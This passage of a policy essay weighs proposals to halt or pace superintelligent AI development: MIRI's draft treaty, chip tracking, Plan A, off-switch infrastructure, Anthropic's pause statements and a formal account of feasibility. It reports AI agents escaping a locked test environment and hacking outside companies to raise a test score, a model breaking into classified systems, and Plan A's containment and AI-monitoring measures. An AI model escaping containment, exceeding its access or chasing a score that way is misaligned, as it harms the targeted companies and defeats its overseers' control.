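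To enforce the limits, governments would have to find the chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a declared site within 120 days. Owners would keep their chips and could go on running existing models. Large data centres are easy to find, since a single H100 draws about as much power as an average American home and satellites can see the transmission lines. The proposal also suggests inspecting every aluminium smelter, in case one now hides a data centre. Small clusters are harder to find, and although the treaty text allows 120 days, the proposal's timetable has clusters near the 16-chip limit registering only in the second year. By the proposal's estimate, smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Scher thinks about three factories in the world make the chips' main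 component, so new chips should be easier to track.

Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. One idea is to slow the connections between groups of chips. This would hinder large training runs, which need the groups to exchange updates constantly, but not the running of finished models. Scher described this and the alternatives as early-stage research, so the draft starts with inspectors who have physical access to the chips.

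Limits on chips would not be enough if researchers kept finding ways to get more out of them. The draft therefore bans research on general-purpose training methods that would bring AI significantly closer to superintelligence or sharply cut the compute it needs. It also restricts work on more efficient AI chips and on training spread across many sites. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars stay legal. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned work, so governments could monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. American law provides a precedent, since it has treated some nuclear research as secret from the moment it exists. Still, Scher calls verifying a research ban one of the plan's weak points. It is probably the weakest, because some of this research needs only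 small experiments, which satellites would miss.

Against a country that broke the rules or stayed outside, members would start with trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers or bomb its data centres. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, and other members would promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council would review each attack, but since it acts by consensus, it could not rule against the United States or China without that country's consent. Those two would restrain each other mostly through their intelligence services and armed forces. A member could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters first, and the others could still attack it if it began to build superintelligence. The proposal concedes that penalties like these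 did not stop North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and later tested a nuclear bomb.

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt all this at once, and sketch a hypothetical path of six stages. In the first, the United States and China would promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would start tracking chips at home. They would then open secure channels and warn each other of major training runs. In the third stage they would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them. The halt would begin only in the fourth stage. The world would prepare for superintelligence during the fifth stage and build it in the sixth.

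### Why not wait and pause later?

Scher and colleagues think governments would fail if they tried to wait and halt AI development shortly before it became dangerous, so that everyone could enjoy the benefits of further progress until then. The first reason is that nobody knows where the dangerous level lies. Developers can find out what a model can do only after they have trained it. Their main forecasting tool, a set of formulas called scaling laws, relates the compute in a training run to how well the model will predict text, but nobody can reliably convert that into a forecast of how good the model will be at, say, AI research. The formulas also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, when both are improving quickly. Scher compares the situation to driving towards a cliff in fog, where you should brake because you don't know how far away the edge is.

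Not knowing how close superintelligence is can't by itself settle when to halt AI development. Nobody knew ten years ago either, and a halt then would have been much too early. The argument also needs some sign that superintelligence is close, and MIRI offers a few. By late 2025, companies were saying that they could not rule out that their models gave novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons, and OpenAI was planning a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. These signs don't show how close superintelligence is, but they make the argument from uncertainty much stronger than it would have been in 2015.

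Stopping also gets harder once somebody has trained a dangerous model. Governments would then have to control who runs it and for what, which takes more intrusive checks than a ban on training. The draft lets people keep using existing models only in the belief that none of them is dangerous in the relevant sense. AI that can do AI research would be a particular problem because it could discover algorithms that make up for the limits on hardware. If such AI were widespread, it would also undermine the checks on research, which depend on the skills being limited to a few thousand specialists whom inspectors can interview.

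New methods could also need far less compute. Even with steady progress, estimated in the draft as a threefold saving each year, the clusters that inspectors have to find would shrink until ordinary home computers became a concern. Progress can also come in jumps that give governments little warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of normal progress. Approaches outside deep learning, the current way of building AI, might need a small fraction of the compute. A reader of MIRI's post thought that 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough for a superintelligence, which one H100 could perform in little more than a day, and no inspectorate could police computing on that scale.

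This last reason also counts against a halt that starts now, because a cheap method could also turn up in its tenth year. Whether one did would depend on the research ban, which is the hardest part of the plan to verify. But an early halt would still help, since far fewer people would be looking for such a method, with far less money. Waiting also lets chips spread to more places. In 2025 the authors thought that large secret state facilities probably didn't exist yet, but that governments might build them as they grasped what superintelligence would mean for their power.

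### Waiting for another warning

Others would wait because they expect a disaster short of extinction to persuade governments to act. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (TIME, September 2026), Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Miotti's earlier *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (June 2026) argues that governments can enforce a ban today because advanced AI requires a huge industrial process, with a handful of companies at its chokepoints. Within a few years the process could become small enough to hide, and eventually terrorists might manage it. A government that waited for a catastrophe might then be unable to enforce a ban. Miotti would have the United States ban superintelligence at home, then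 build a coalition that used export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone who tried to develop it.

Miotti's own example suggests that a warning may achieve little. The head of the US National Security Agency confirmed that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into almost all of its classified systems within hours. The government responded with voluntary reviews of new models and, later, export controls. If a model can already do this, the draft seems too lenient in letting existing models keep running.

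Yudkowsky and Soares think that warnings are likely to mislead. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on their book's website, they argue that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy mistake that left people time to respond. Any warning would come from a much weaker AI, so people could easily learn the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a devastating bioweapon, for example, the labs might say that the real danger was bad people with AI, and that they had to hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. The response to Mythos fits this fairly well, since officials treated it as a hacking problem. But this is one case, and a warning that killed people might have a different effect.

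Miotti answers critics who call a halt unrealistic by saying that people said the same about nuclear non-proliferation, and nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in a conflict since 1945. The comparison is weaker than it seems because, as Scher and colleagues note, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all got the bomb despite the treaty. A few failures in fifty years is a good record for controlling nuclear weapons, but on Miotti's view a single failure with superintelligence would be fatal.

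### What "possible now" can mean

Scher and colleagues concede that, as of mid-2025, the American and Chinese governments were not worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. In the July 2026 version of their paper, they still say that the political will does not exist. Miotti finds "minimal appetite in Washington" for international cooperation. There has been some movement since. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) reported in September on American and British bills that would ban the technology, though neither country can legislate for China.

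The claim that a halt is possible now concerns whether governments could carry one out and what would follow, not whether they will choose to. Scher and colleagues are fairly confident that governments could carry out the agreement for large data centres, but less confident for small clusters and research. They claim that leaders would find the will to act if they understood the risk, but don't estimate how likely leaders are to understand it.

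On Lawford-Smith's account, a halt can therefore be feasible for the two governments acting together but largely infeasible for MIRI or ControlAI, which would first have to persuade them. The quality of the draft does little to help these groups persuade the governments.

MIRI replies that many policies lack political will until they suddenly have it, perhaps after a near miss or a surge of public support, and that leaders will then need a text to work from. That is a good reason to write the draft, but its thresholds become outdated with time. The team chose them for an agreement that would take effect within one or two years, and one of those years has passed. The longer the delay, the more capable a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP becomes, so negotiators would probably have to start from a lower figure.

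Governments could begin at once on steps much more modest than a halt. The proposals are to locate the world's AI chips, set up hotlines between Washington and Beijing, and fund research on verification. An earlier version of the treaty on the book's website, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, advises against steps that merely keep the option of a shutdown open, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer in time. Yet the first two stages of the later plan are steps of this kind, since they would not stop any training runs. People who want a halt now and people who want to build an "off switch" first could therefore ask for many of the same things over the next year or two.

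### Getting out of a halt

Plan A, the best-known rival to MIRI's draft, has an end date. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the researchers behind Plan A think people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it. MIRI's draft has no end date. It lists conditions that leaders might set for lifting the halt, including a years-long record of success in alignment research (work on giving AI systems the aims people intend) and a single, globally monitored project to take development further. The draft leaves the details open and has only one sentence on the sixth stage, in which the world builds superintelligence.

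Advocates of Plan A object that this is no exit plan, partly because the draft would slow down the work the exit depends on. They want to keep developing AI up to the strongest systems that people can still control, and then use those systems for safety research. Under the draft, safety researchers would mostly be limited to the models that existed when the halt began, though the technical body could approve larger training runs for some safety work. Scher and colleagues reply that early human-level systems may be unable to solve the problem or may not be trustworthy enough to help, and that systems that could solve it would be more dangerous to create. They call relying on this approach an "irresponsible gamble". The main disagreement is over whether AI can be capable enough to do hard safety research and still be safe to use, and nobody has shown that it can or that it can't.

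The draft does provide a procedure for loosening the rules. The technical body can propose new thresholds, all members meet every three years to review the agreement, and the Executive Council can amend it. Supporters add that a more detailed plan would be guesswork, since the people deciding later will know more. That is reasonable, but the draft doesn't address a problem with the consensus rule. If Washington concluded that the safety problems were solved and Beijing disagreed, Washington could only wait or withdraw, and it would lose its chips if it withdrew.

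Critics also object to the length of the halt. The authors claim only that it might have to last for decades, not that it must. A five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially and still not be enough, and leaders who have prepared for a long halt can end it early. But a long halt would also prolong the government's powers to track chips and watch researchers, which the authors admit an authoritarian could abuse. They answer that without an agreement, one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence.

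A halt of several decades might also end in a sudden jump, because chips and ideas could pile up and let development resume much faster than before, leaving less time to notice problems. The research restrictions would reduce this risk by limiting the stock of new algorithms and better chips. Supporters of the draft also argue that a world able to hold a halt for thirty years could choose to restart slowly, which assumes that governments end the halt on purpose. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders who suspect a rival's secret project may one day consider dropping the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. If the agreement collapsed that way, the restart would be a race that nobody could slow down.

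## The view that the means to halt should be built first and used later

Many people who fear superintelligence think that governments cannot carry out a halt yet and should spend the next few years making sure they can. MIRI itself proposed this six months before it released its draft agreement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls for an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let the world stop frontier AI on demand. A separate decision to use the switch would start the "Halt", a global moratorium lasting until researchers had good grounds to think they could continue safely, perhaps decades later.

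### An off switch

Barnett and Scher want both the means to halt AI and the halt itself, but they know that many people don't want a halt. They think it should still be uncontroversial that humanity ought to be able to stop if it decides to. Someone who doubts that AI will escape human control might want governments to have that ability anyway, in case terrorists start using AI or it destabilises relations between great powers.

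Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, made the same case to a Canadian parliamentary committee. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, Bourgon said that the world needs the ability to agree to stop pushing the frontier, and to verify and enforce the agreement, but added, "We're not there yet." Bourgon said that the political will is also missing, but that governments should build the capability so that they have the option. Bourgon also conceded that the name "off switch" is misleading, because it would only restrict work on the most powerful general systems, not shut down all AI.

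*The Closing Window* (2026) defines the goal more exactly. The world has preserved the option to restrain AI if major governments could still impose sufficient restrictions after coming to believe that further frontier development posed unacceptable risks. In Gilabert's terms, this definition covers acting and the consequence but takes deciding for granted, so governments could have the means to restrain AI and never use them.

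It is less clear how much of the switch can exist before anyone has agreed to a halt. Engineers can develop inspection tools, and lawyers can draft treaties and emergency plans. But the restrictions in *The Closing Window*, which follow the MIRI draft, work only if the chips are already in monitored data centres and the factories send new chips nowhere else. The MIRI draft would give owners 120 days to move their chips, which is a long time in an emergency. For a switch to work within days, governments would have to accept much of the intrusion of a halt in advance, including foreign inspectors in their data centres. Monitoring would also have to expand as AI improved, to cover even small clusters if these could run a dangerous model.

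Barnett and Scher compare their plan with three others: a national project in which the United States races for dominance, a continuation of today's light regulation, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. In their judgment, the risk of losing control of AI is low only under their own plan. But they rate the plan's risk of locking in a bad political order as medium, no better than under light regulation or the standoff, and they concede that the plan is hard to implement and "not a complete strategy". So even they see some danger in building the switch, presumably because a government that can find every large cluster and stop the work on it has a great deal of power.

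### What the companies and their staff have asked for

In June 2026 the idea got support from Anthropic, which would itself have to stop under a global halt. The company's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, argues that AI may soon be able to design and train its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. In May, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company merged. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

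Claude was weaker at choosing what to work on. Favaro and Clark asked Claude what it would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. A second copy of Claude, which could see how things had turned out, preferred Claude's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred Claude's suggestion only about 20 percent of the time. Favaro and Clark expect AI development to become substantially automated, with people still setting the direction, and consider full self-improvement plausible after that.

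They then say what Anthropic would do if there were systems that let developers verify that others had really stopped: "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier did so too. Fortune (2026) reported this as Anthropic urging an industry-wide pause, but the text calls only for the option to pause, and describes what Anthropic would probably do under conditions that don't yet hold.

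A pause would require several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop on the same terms and be able to check on one another. The labs would also have to agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what ends it, and who judges whether either has happened. Favaro and Clark think all this is harder than nuclear arms control, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and whoever carried on in secret could take the lead. They note that Cold War inspection regimes took decades to build, and add, "We don't have that long."

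A few weeks later, on July 21, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios, Sam Altman said that the incident had forced OpenAI to pause model training, and later that the industry might have to pace development to give society time "to harden".

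*Pacing the Frontier* came out on July 28, a week after that disclosure. By the end of the day, 1,134 people had signed it, 267 of them anonymously, according to *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026). The first names on the statement's site include Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, as well as Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. It is unusual for people at competing companies to agree on a text.

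They could agree partly because they ask for so little. After two paragraphs of explanation, their only request is one sentence about tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not mention a halt or ask anyone to slow down. They do not say what would justify a slowdown, how large it should be, or who would decide, and they do not promise that their own companies would comply. None of the first twenty people listed on the site works at a Chinese company, although the tools would be of little use without China.

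Some of the signatories went further in their personal comments. Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, wrote that people must build the tools "before we need them". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, without waiting for the government. He also thought the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. That common knowledge could matter more than the request itself if the race between labs is a coordination game, in which a lab will slow down only if it is confident enough that its rivals will too. But the statement shows only that many people at rival labs want to be able to slow down, which gives no lab a reason to expect that another will.

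### Plan A

The most detailed account of what the tools might look like is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors released in July 2026. It describes how the next fourteen years would go if the United States adopted their proposal, Plan A. They recommend the policies but don't expect governments to adopt them, and they intend the consequences as predictions of what would happen if governments did. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040. AI Futures Project says it would have arrived in 2030 without a deal.

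Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the Plan A scenario, explains it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). By 2029, a series of alarming AI incidents has convinced the US government that it has no control over events while the race continues. It proposes joint regulation to China, which accepts because it has similar worries about the speed of change and, being behind, would gain from an enforced tie. The scenario assumes that the US acts wisely and tries to portray everyone else realistically. It is therefore mostly an argument that a deal would work if Washington decided on one, with much less on how Washington would come to that decision.

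The deal has to work even if each side expects the other to cheat. The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is fairly easy because only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories can make them. They then trace existing chips, most of which are in data centres too big to hide, and find the rest through sales records. All the chips go to licensed data centres that the other side can audit. Alexander thinks the monitoring equipment for these sites would take one or two years to get ready. This equipment is the part of the off switch that engineers could build before any agreement, and *Pacing the Frontier* seems mainly to be asking for it.

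Astral Codex Ten puts the share of chips that the two governments can find at 98.5 percent, so a cheater might keep 1.5 percent hidden. A supplement to the scenario estimates, with 80 percent confidence, that a Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear evidence. In the scenario, the secret project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips. The world has about 200 million and uses roughly half of them for AI research, so legitimate research has about 200 times as much computing power as the secret project.

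A project of that size could perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that the MIRI draft would allow anyone without a special exception, in just over half an hour. Under the MIRI draft, even a modest secret project might overtake the rest of the world, which would have stopped developing AI. Under Plan A, a secret project would fall further behind, because everyone else would keep developing AI in the open with far more chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project would then need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage, which is reassuring only if the open projects are safe.

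The plan also requires companies to make their AI research public, so that other countries can see what is going on. The drawback is that cheaters can read it too. Plan A's answer is to get most of its progress from building more chips and to hold back improvements in algorithms, since a secret project can copy an algorithm but not a data centre full of hardware. (*Agreements Have a Clock* tests how long such an arrangement would leave each country to react to a breach.)

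One reader told AI Futures Project that this doesn't go far enough. If researchers can keep talking freely, the reader argued, someone will probably publish a method efficient enough to make superhuman AI on modest hardware, and controls on giant data centres will no longer help. The reader would limit advanced knowledge to people with a security clearance and make spreading it a serious crime. One of the plan's authors replied that such limits on speech would probably make the public worse at judging the risks of AI, but was open to them if there were the political will. A second objection is that both governments would still hold any dangerous method their researchers found, and each could use it in secret.

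### Why pause later?

In the scenario, the two countries speed up AI development in the early 2030s. Companies train better models under a capability limit that both governments raise at the same rate. They stop in 2035, when AI is about as good as the best human experts, and spend the next five years using these systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe. (Alexander's summary allows about ten years for this.) Around 2040, once people are very confident that the AIs share human aims, they give the AIs some of the highest powers of government, such as the final say over nuclear weapons, and development restarts.

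MIRI's answer to this, as described above, is that nobody knows where the dangerous level lies. The AI Futures Project thinks there is also a danger in going too slowly. Astral Codex Ten lists four risks that grow as an agreement drags on:

| Risk of going too slowly | Roughly how long the world has |
|---|---|
| The agreement falls apart | A decade or two |
| A secret project gains a decisive advantage | Somewhat more than a decade |
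| Dangerous AI becomes trainable on university-scale hardware, so inspectors can no longer track it | A few decades |
| War, engineered pandemics or other disasters happen that AI could have helped to prevent | Decades, but not centuries |

On the first risk, Alexander cites the nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia, which lasted a few decades before Russia's war in Ukraine undid them, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years. The third estimate looks optimistic unless the limits on algorithms work. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given training run falls threefold each year. If that continued for ten years, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need fewer than two. Alexander says there are cheap ways to slow this decline, but stopping it completely might take measures that look authoritarian.

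An agreement would not last forever, so it matters what people do with the time. Suppose the two governments can keep one in place for ten years whatever they do. If they halt at once, safety researchers get ten years with today's models. If they let AI improve under supervision for five years and then halt, the halt lasts only five years, but researchers can work with millions of AIs as good as the best people in the field. The second option is much better if those AIs can do the research and be trusted to do it honestly. Otherwise it is worse, because the world has spent half of the agreement getting closer to the danger.

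There is a little evidence on whether AI can do the research. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model well when its only supervisor is a weaker one. The score was how much of the performance gap a method closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. Anthropic adds that the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, and that people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

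This result supports the case for pausing later, because it shows AI doing useful safety work well before it matches the best experts. But the agents had a score to measure their progress, and nobody has a comparable score for whether a superintelligence would behave well once people could no longer correct it. Plan A's supporters can reply that better AIs might find such a measure, and that people could continue the pause if they couldn't.

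Alexander doesn't assume that the AIs would have the right aims, so Plan A relies mainly on control, meaning measures that would keep an AI from doing harm even if it wanted to. The AIs would stay in data centres with connections so slow that copying one out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would watch them and report anything suspicious to people, while testers kept trying to break the security. Alexander admits that none of this would hold a true superintelligence, so the plan depends on stopping before one is built.

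The escape of OpenAI's agents in July casts doubt on this part of the plan. Those agents were much weaker than the ones Plan A would hold, and they escaped in pursuit of a test score. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the plan's data centres would be built for containment from the start, by companies that no longer had to hurry. But the escape does suggest that AI companies have a lot to learn about containment and need to learn it before 2035.

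Public support is another reason to wait. People who benefit from AI might be more willing to keep an agreement going, and Plan A promises enormous benefits. In the scenario, the United States starts paying every citizen a yearly dividend in 2033, which rises from $25,000 to $1.6 million by 2035. Alexander calls this part of the scenario a "pleasant fantasy", though the AI Futures Project has an economic model behind it. If growth were even a small fraction of that, a halt in 2035 would be easier to pay for than one today. It would probably also be harder to agree on, because people would be giving up more.

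An early halt may also leave more unused computing power, which would make the restart more sudden, but this applies to Plan A at least as much. In *Plan A*, a list of topics for further research, Larsen (2026) reports Tom Davidson's criticism that the plan piles up "dry tinder". The plan deliberately builds a vast stock of chips and then forbids people to use them for the most dangerous research. If the agreement broke down in 2037, people could quickly switch the chips to that research, starting from AI as good as the best human experts. A breakdown soon after an early halt would start from weaker models and fewer chips.

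Larsen suggests a version that would limit chips instead of algorithms, which would also be easier to enforce. One reader of the scenario thought that tight limits on chips could delay things by 15 to 30 years in many cases. But if the projects that followed the rules had fewer chips, a secret project would be less far behind, and it would get the better algorithms too. The planners have to choose between the risk of cheating and the risk of a sudden restart, and the AI Futures Project doesn't claim to have settled the matter. Several of its members seem unsure even about the later pause. The scenario includes a Plan S, in which the world shuts down frontier development, and one author told readers that it "might even be better than Plan A".

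By December 2026 the AI Futures Project wanted a halt much sooner than the one in its own story. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes for the group that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. The United States should then try very hard to negotiate either Plan A or Plan S, which Lifland identifies with the MIRI draft. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, Lifland thinks American companies should resume, as slowly as they can without losing.

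This is less of a reversal than it looks. The pause in 2035 would give people time to do safety research with strong AI, while the pause Lifland wants now would give governments time to reach an agreement. One of the scenario's authors had said in July that starting early was very important, because secret projects become much more worrying if the deal begins when AI is already automating its own development. But the change does weaken the idea that governments can build the tools first and stop AI development later. If the tools take one or two years to build and AI is improving quickly, governments may have to pause development for a while to finish building them.

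### Whether preparing excuses racing

A promise to stop later requires no sacrifice today, and the people making it are often in the lead. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, made this criticism within a week of Anthropic's text. He proposed that the lab with the best model agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could (quoted in Willison, 2026). The frontier would then stay where it was. Anthropic had the best model at the time and was using it for that research. Howard doesn't want AI to slow down at all and was only accusing the company of inconsistency.

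Others suspected a sales pitch. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* noted that the text appeared days after Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public, and soon after investors had valued it at close to $1 trillion. Sceptics can see warnings like this as a way to steer regulators while the company keeps racing. They may be right about the motive, but a warning can be true even if the company profits from it. A more useful question is whether the promise changes what the company does.

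Anthropic's promise applies only once developers can verify that others have stopped. The company can race as fast as it likes without breaking its word until somebody builds the means of verification, even if that never happens. Anthropic said it would help build them by doing research and bringing together governments, civil society and rival companies, but a company that was only looking for an excuse might have said the same.

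Anthropic argues that stopping alone would achieve little. Favaro and Clark admit that one lab could pause immediately, but they say this would change who was in front without starting the wider deliberation that the world lacks, and could make everyone less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. This is a fair answer to Howard too, because Howard's rule holds the frontier still only if the next lab to take the lead also obeys it, and the labs already have that coordination problem. But Anthropic's argument justifies going only as fast as competition requires, and a lab with a comfortable lead could slow down somewhat without losing it.

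Anthropic has since made a small move in this direction. On November 30, Amodei followed the call for pacing with a second essay, which proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future ones. He committed Anthropic to trying out a 14-day wait, which amounts to following Howard's rule for two weeks at a time.

Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of what this would achieve. The estimates are medians with wide uncertainty and assume that developers apply the waiting period to every improvement.

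| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Another measure, postponing one large training run by six weeks while research continued, would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days. Lifland welcomes the waiting period, partly as practice, but the gains are tiny next to the many years of slowdown that the AI Futures Project thinks the world needs.

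The November essay also makes Anthropic's earlier promise harder to interpret. According to Lifland, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and it can be built safely. Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This doesn't strictly contradict the June text, in which Anthropic expected to pause if others verifiably did. But a company whose chief executive thinks a pause is undesirable has little reason to hurry with the tools that would make one feasible, and its promise depends on those tools.

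The same charge is weaker against the AI Futures Project. Its scenario puts the agreement in 2029, which could reassure a government that wanted to delay. But the project says it picked a date because a story needs one, and that it would like governments to adopt something like Plan A soon because it doesn't know how much time is left. Its call in December for an immediate pause is consistent with that.

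Barnett and Scher are also hard to accuse of making excuses, since they don't run an AI company and they want the halt as well as the switch. Gilabert's dynamic duties likewise require agents to make an outcome achievable and then achieve it. A lab that accepted only the first part could go on preparing indefinitely. A trigger for the pause would make that harder, and Favaro and Clark themselves say a credible pause needs one, but neither their text nor *Pacing the Frontier* proposes any. Plan A's trigger is AI reaching the level of the best human experts, though somebody would still have to judge when that had happened.

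## Whether an option can close by degrees

Miotti, like Scher and colleagues, expects a halt to get harder to police the longer governments wait. The binary test of feasibility can't describe this gradual closing, because it counts an option as either possible or impossible. Waiting must therefore reduce the degree of feasibility, which is the chance that the best available action would succeed.

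That measure needs a date. Silva points out that Gilabert and Lawford-Smith mention time when they define binary feasibility and leave it out when they define the scalar kind, although their argument seems to need it in both places. With the date put in, the feasibility of a halt at time t is the chance of success of the best course open to the agent at t:

F(t) = the highest value of P(halt | *a*) among all the courses of action *a* open to the agent at time t

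Foreclosure, the loss of an option over time, is then a lasting fall in F(t).

### Routes, odds and the last step

A government that wants a halt could try to find existing AI chips, control the few factories that make new ones, or restrict the research that makes AI more efficient. If smugglers scattered so many chips that the government could no longer hope to find them all, it could still try to control the factories.

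Losing a route lowers F(t) only if it was the best one. Suppose, hypothetically, that controlling the factories has a 40 percent chance of producing a halt and finding the existing chips has a 30 percent chance. If smuggling makes the chips impossible to find, F(t) stays at 40 percent, but the government is worse off because it has no fallback if a new factory opens beyond its control. Because F(t) can stay the same while the option becomes more fragile, an assessment of whether a halt is becoming infeasible should also count the remaining routes.

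An option can also stay open but work less often. Inspectors could keep looking for illegal chip clusters as the clusters got smaller, but they would miss more of them.

The last step in closing an option reduces the chance on every route to zero, and only that step changes the result of the binary test. For a halt, the clearest candidate is somebody building a superintelligence that people cannot switch off. That could happen while a halt still had a fairly good chance, so an option's odds may fall by half over five years and then drop to zero in an afternoon.

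### A toy example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A government wants a worldwide halt and cannot impose one alone. It succeeds if enforcement is technically possible and the other states agree:

P(halt) = P(enforcement possible) × P(others agree, given that it is possible)

| | Year 0 | Year 3 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that enforcement is technically possible | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
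| Chance that the others agree, given that it is | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Chance that a halt begun in that year succeeds | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

A halt begun in year 3 is more than twice as likely to succeed as one begun in year 0, even though enforcement gets harder throughout. By year 3 the chance of agreement has quadrupled, while the technical chance has fallen by a factor of only 1.6. Between years 3 and 6 the chance of agreement grows by half but the technical chance falls by a factor of 2.5, so the chance of success drops. The chance of agreement can't exceed 100%, so if the technical chance keeps falling towards zero, the chance of success must eventually fall too.

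Whether waiting makes sense depends heavily on the chance of agreement in year 0 (the first entry in the second row). If it were 0.25 instead of 0.1, a halt begun at once would do as well as one begun in year 3, and above 0.25 it would do better. MIRI's admission that the political will doesn't exist yet therefore counts against its advice not to wait, unless enforcement is getting harder much faster than in this example.

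If engineers spend the six years building inspection tools and raise the technical chance in year 6 from 0.2 to 0.5, a halt begun then has a chance of 0.30, the best so far. In year 0, even perfect inspection tools, which would have raised the technical chance from 0.8 to 1, would have added only 0.02, because hardly anyone would have agreed to a halt. Technical preparation raises the chance of a halt in proportion to the political will that eventually meets it, and political will raises that chance in proportion to technical readiness.

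A government would prefer to combine the technical chance of year 0 with the agreement of year 6, which would give 0.48, but that may not be possible. If people agree to a halt because AI has become frightening, the same progress has probably made enforcement harder.

In the example, feasibility also differs between agents. If the United States and China count as one agent, their own willingness is no longer a matter of chance, so the feasibility of a halt for them is close to the top row of the table, which falls throughout. For a third government or a campaign group, feasibility is the product in the bottom row. A halt can therefore become less feasible for the two powers from the start while it is still becoming more feasible for everyone who hopes to persuade them.

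### Hard limits behind soft constraints

The toy example treats every obstacle as shifting the odds. Wiens (2014), in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, thinks this misses the hard limits on the economic, institutional and cultural resources that people can obtain, even if those limits are very hard to locate.

Wiens adapts an idea from economics, the production possibility frontier, which marks the limits of what combinations of goods an economy can produce with its labour, capital and materials. Wiens applies it to political outcomes and counts resources of every kind, including technology, institutions and motivation. People can convert some resources into others, for example by spending money and political effort on better institutions, but only within limits, and whatever they spend on one purpose they can't spend on another. An outcome is feasible only if people can turn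 their present stock of resources into one sufficient to bring it about. Wiens offers this as a necessary condition and leaves open what else feasibility requires.

The resources also have to be available together. In Wiens's example, a reform needs 12 units of institutional capacity, 20 of motivation, 5 of technology and $15 million. People might be able to get any one of these but not all four, because getting one uses up what they need for another. A halt could run into the same problem. A government might be able to weaken China's AI industry with export controls, or win enough Chinese trust to get inspectors into data centres, but doing the first could well prevent the second.

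Wiens notes that some choices close off certain futures for good. On this account, an option closes when people can no longer reach any stock of resources that would be enough to achieve it. They may not notice when this happens because they can't see where the frontier is, so a task that looks hard but possible may already be impossible.

Silva replies that if a limit on money or institutions really is hard, it was never a soft constraint, so its existence doesn't show that there are no soft constraints of the same kind. Silva also argues that resources belong to particular agents, so what matters is what the agent in question can draw on, not what the world as a whole has. Volunteers campaigning for healthcare reform may run out of time and money, while Congress would need only a vote.

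Silva adds that Wiens would make people assess too much at once. To find out whether you can bake a chocolate cake next Sunday, you don't have to check whether you could also cook every other dish you like. Silva would first ask whether an agent can bring about a single outcome, and work out later which outcomes are compatible.

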